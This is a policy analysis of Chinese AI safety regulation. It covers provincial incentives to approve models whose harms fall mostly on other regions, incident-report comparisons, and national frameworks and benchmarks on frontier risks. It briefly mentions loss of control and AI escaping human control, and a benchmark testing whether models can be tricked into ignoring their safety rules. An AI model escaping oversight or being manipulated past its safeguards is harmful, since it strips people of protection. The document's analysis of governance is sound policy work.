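A chatbot is available throughout the country from the day it launches, so most of the harm from an unsafe one falls outside the province that tested it. If the harm is spread evenly over the population, Beijing's residents suffer less than 2% of it, and residents of Guangdong, the most populous province, suffer about 9%. Suppose a model would bring Guangdong a benefit worth 1 and has a 10% chance of causing harm worth 20 nationwide. The expected harm is 2, so the country would be better off without the model. Guangdong's share of that harm is 0.18, so a provincial government that considered only its own residents would approve the model.

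Harm from AI can be easier to trace than river pollution, because a river mixes waste from many factories. The incentive to ignore harm to outsiders should therefore be weak for political failures, which users can easily expose, and strong for harms that no one connects to a particular model. It is strongest for models that people abroad can download, because the victims may be outside China.

The CAC can respond to harms that have little to do with political content, but in one case it took a magazine investigation and widespread anger to make it act. In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* described how the algorithms of two food-delivery companies pushed drivers to run red lights and ride against traffic. Eleven months later the CAC included protections for such workers in its draft rules on algorithms. Advisers who had worked on the draft told Sheehan that the article had prompted these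 provisions. Both companies later said they had loosened their delivery times.

Holding provinces responsible for readings at their borders seems to have produced some extra effort there. This suggests a similar remedy for AI, using the incident reports that companies have to file in place of border readings. If the CAC recorded which province had tested the service in each report, it could compare provinces by serious incidents per million users. But companies might then report fewer incidents to protect a friendly local office, just as officials kept accidental deaths below their ceilings. The comparison would also miss any harm that nobody attributed to AI.

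### Risks without an agreed measure

Dangerous AI capabilities still have no common unit of measurement, such as the milligrams per liter used in the pollution targets. Concordia AI has its own indices and thresholds, but provincial leaders' careers do not depend on them.

Official Chinese tests have also focused more on whether a model complies with domestic laws, policies and values. Foreign tests have tended to emphasize frontier risks (dangers from the most advanced models) and malicious intentions. This comparison comes from a report by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, as summarized in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. CAICT thought testers could give low priority to risks that had not yet threatened the physical world, although it called for long-term monitoring as capabilities advance. This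 is a problem because a catastrophic risk may not cause smaller physical harms first.

Without a measure of catastrophic risks, officials are more likely to neglect them than to manipulate figures about them. The evidence on falsified air-quality readings would become relevant only if the government introduced a score for dangerous capabilities and made local officials' careers depend on it.

### National steps toward testing frontier risks

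The central government has begun to pay more attention to these risks. A Carnegie Endowment analysis (2025) found that the second version of China's AI safety governance framework discussed catastrophic risks in more depth than the first. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) describes Chinese policymakers as preparing for some of the dangers that researchers at the American company Anthropic have warned about. In September 2026, according to Concordia AI's newsletter, China's AI regulator drew attention to loss of control and the combination of AI and biology. TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, released a third version of the framework the same month.

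Official testing has changed more slowly than these documents. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* noted that the first national AI security standards, released in 2025, kept their drafts' focus on current harms. In 2026 TC260 published a 90-page report on AI agents that identified 11 threats and concentrated on near-term problems such as data leaks and unauthorized use of tools, according to *AI Safety in China*. The report also recommended limits on what agents may do on their own and ways for people to intervene, which suggests some concern about loss of control.

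In July an institute under the industry ministry began recruiting companies and experts to build a new safety benchmark. Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, reports that it will cover 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as the national filing standard. Its six dimensions include content safety, fairness and privacy, but none is devoted to biological weapons or loss of control. The benchmark will also test whether models can be tricked into ignoring their safety rules, which the filing standard's average scores do not measure well. This could make content tests more realistic without extending them to catastrophic risks.

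CAICT's 2026 assessments include the security of AI models that write software. Companies can choose to register, and CAICT issues certificates and publicizes the results, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. Officials can learn how to measure a new risk from an optional test, but a company that expects to do badly can stay away. Nothing public indicates that a model now has to pass a test for frontier risks before the CAC will accept its filing.

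These steps all come from national bodies. If one of those bodies eventually runs a compulsory test for dangerous capabilities, it could employ the few available specialists in one place, and local governments would have less influence over the result. Provincial offices would probably then leave these risks to the national testers. Political content would be reviewed both locally and nationally, but biological weapons risks only nationally, so for those risks the quality of the national test would matter more than anything the province did.
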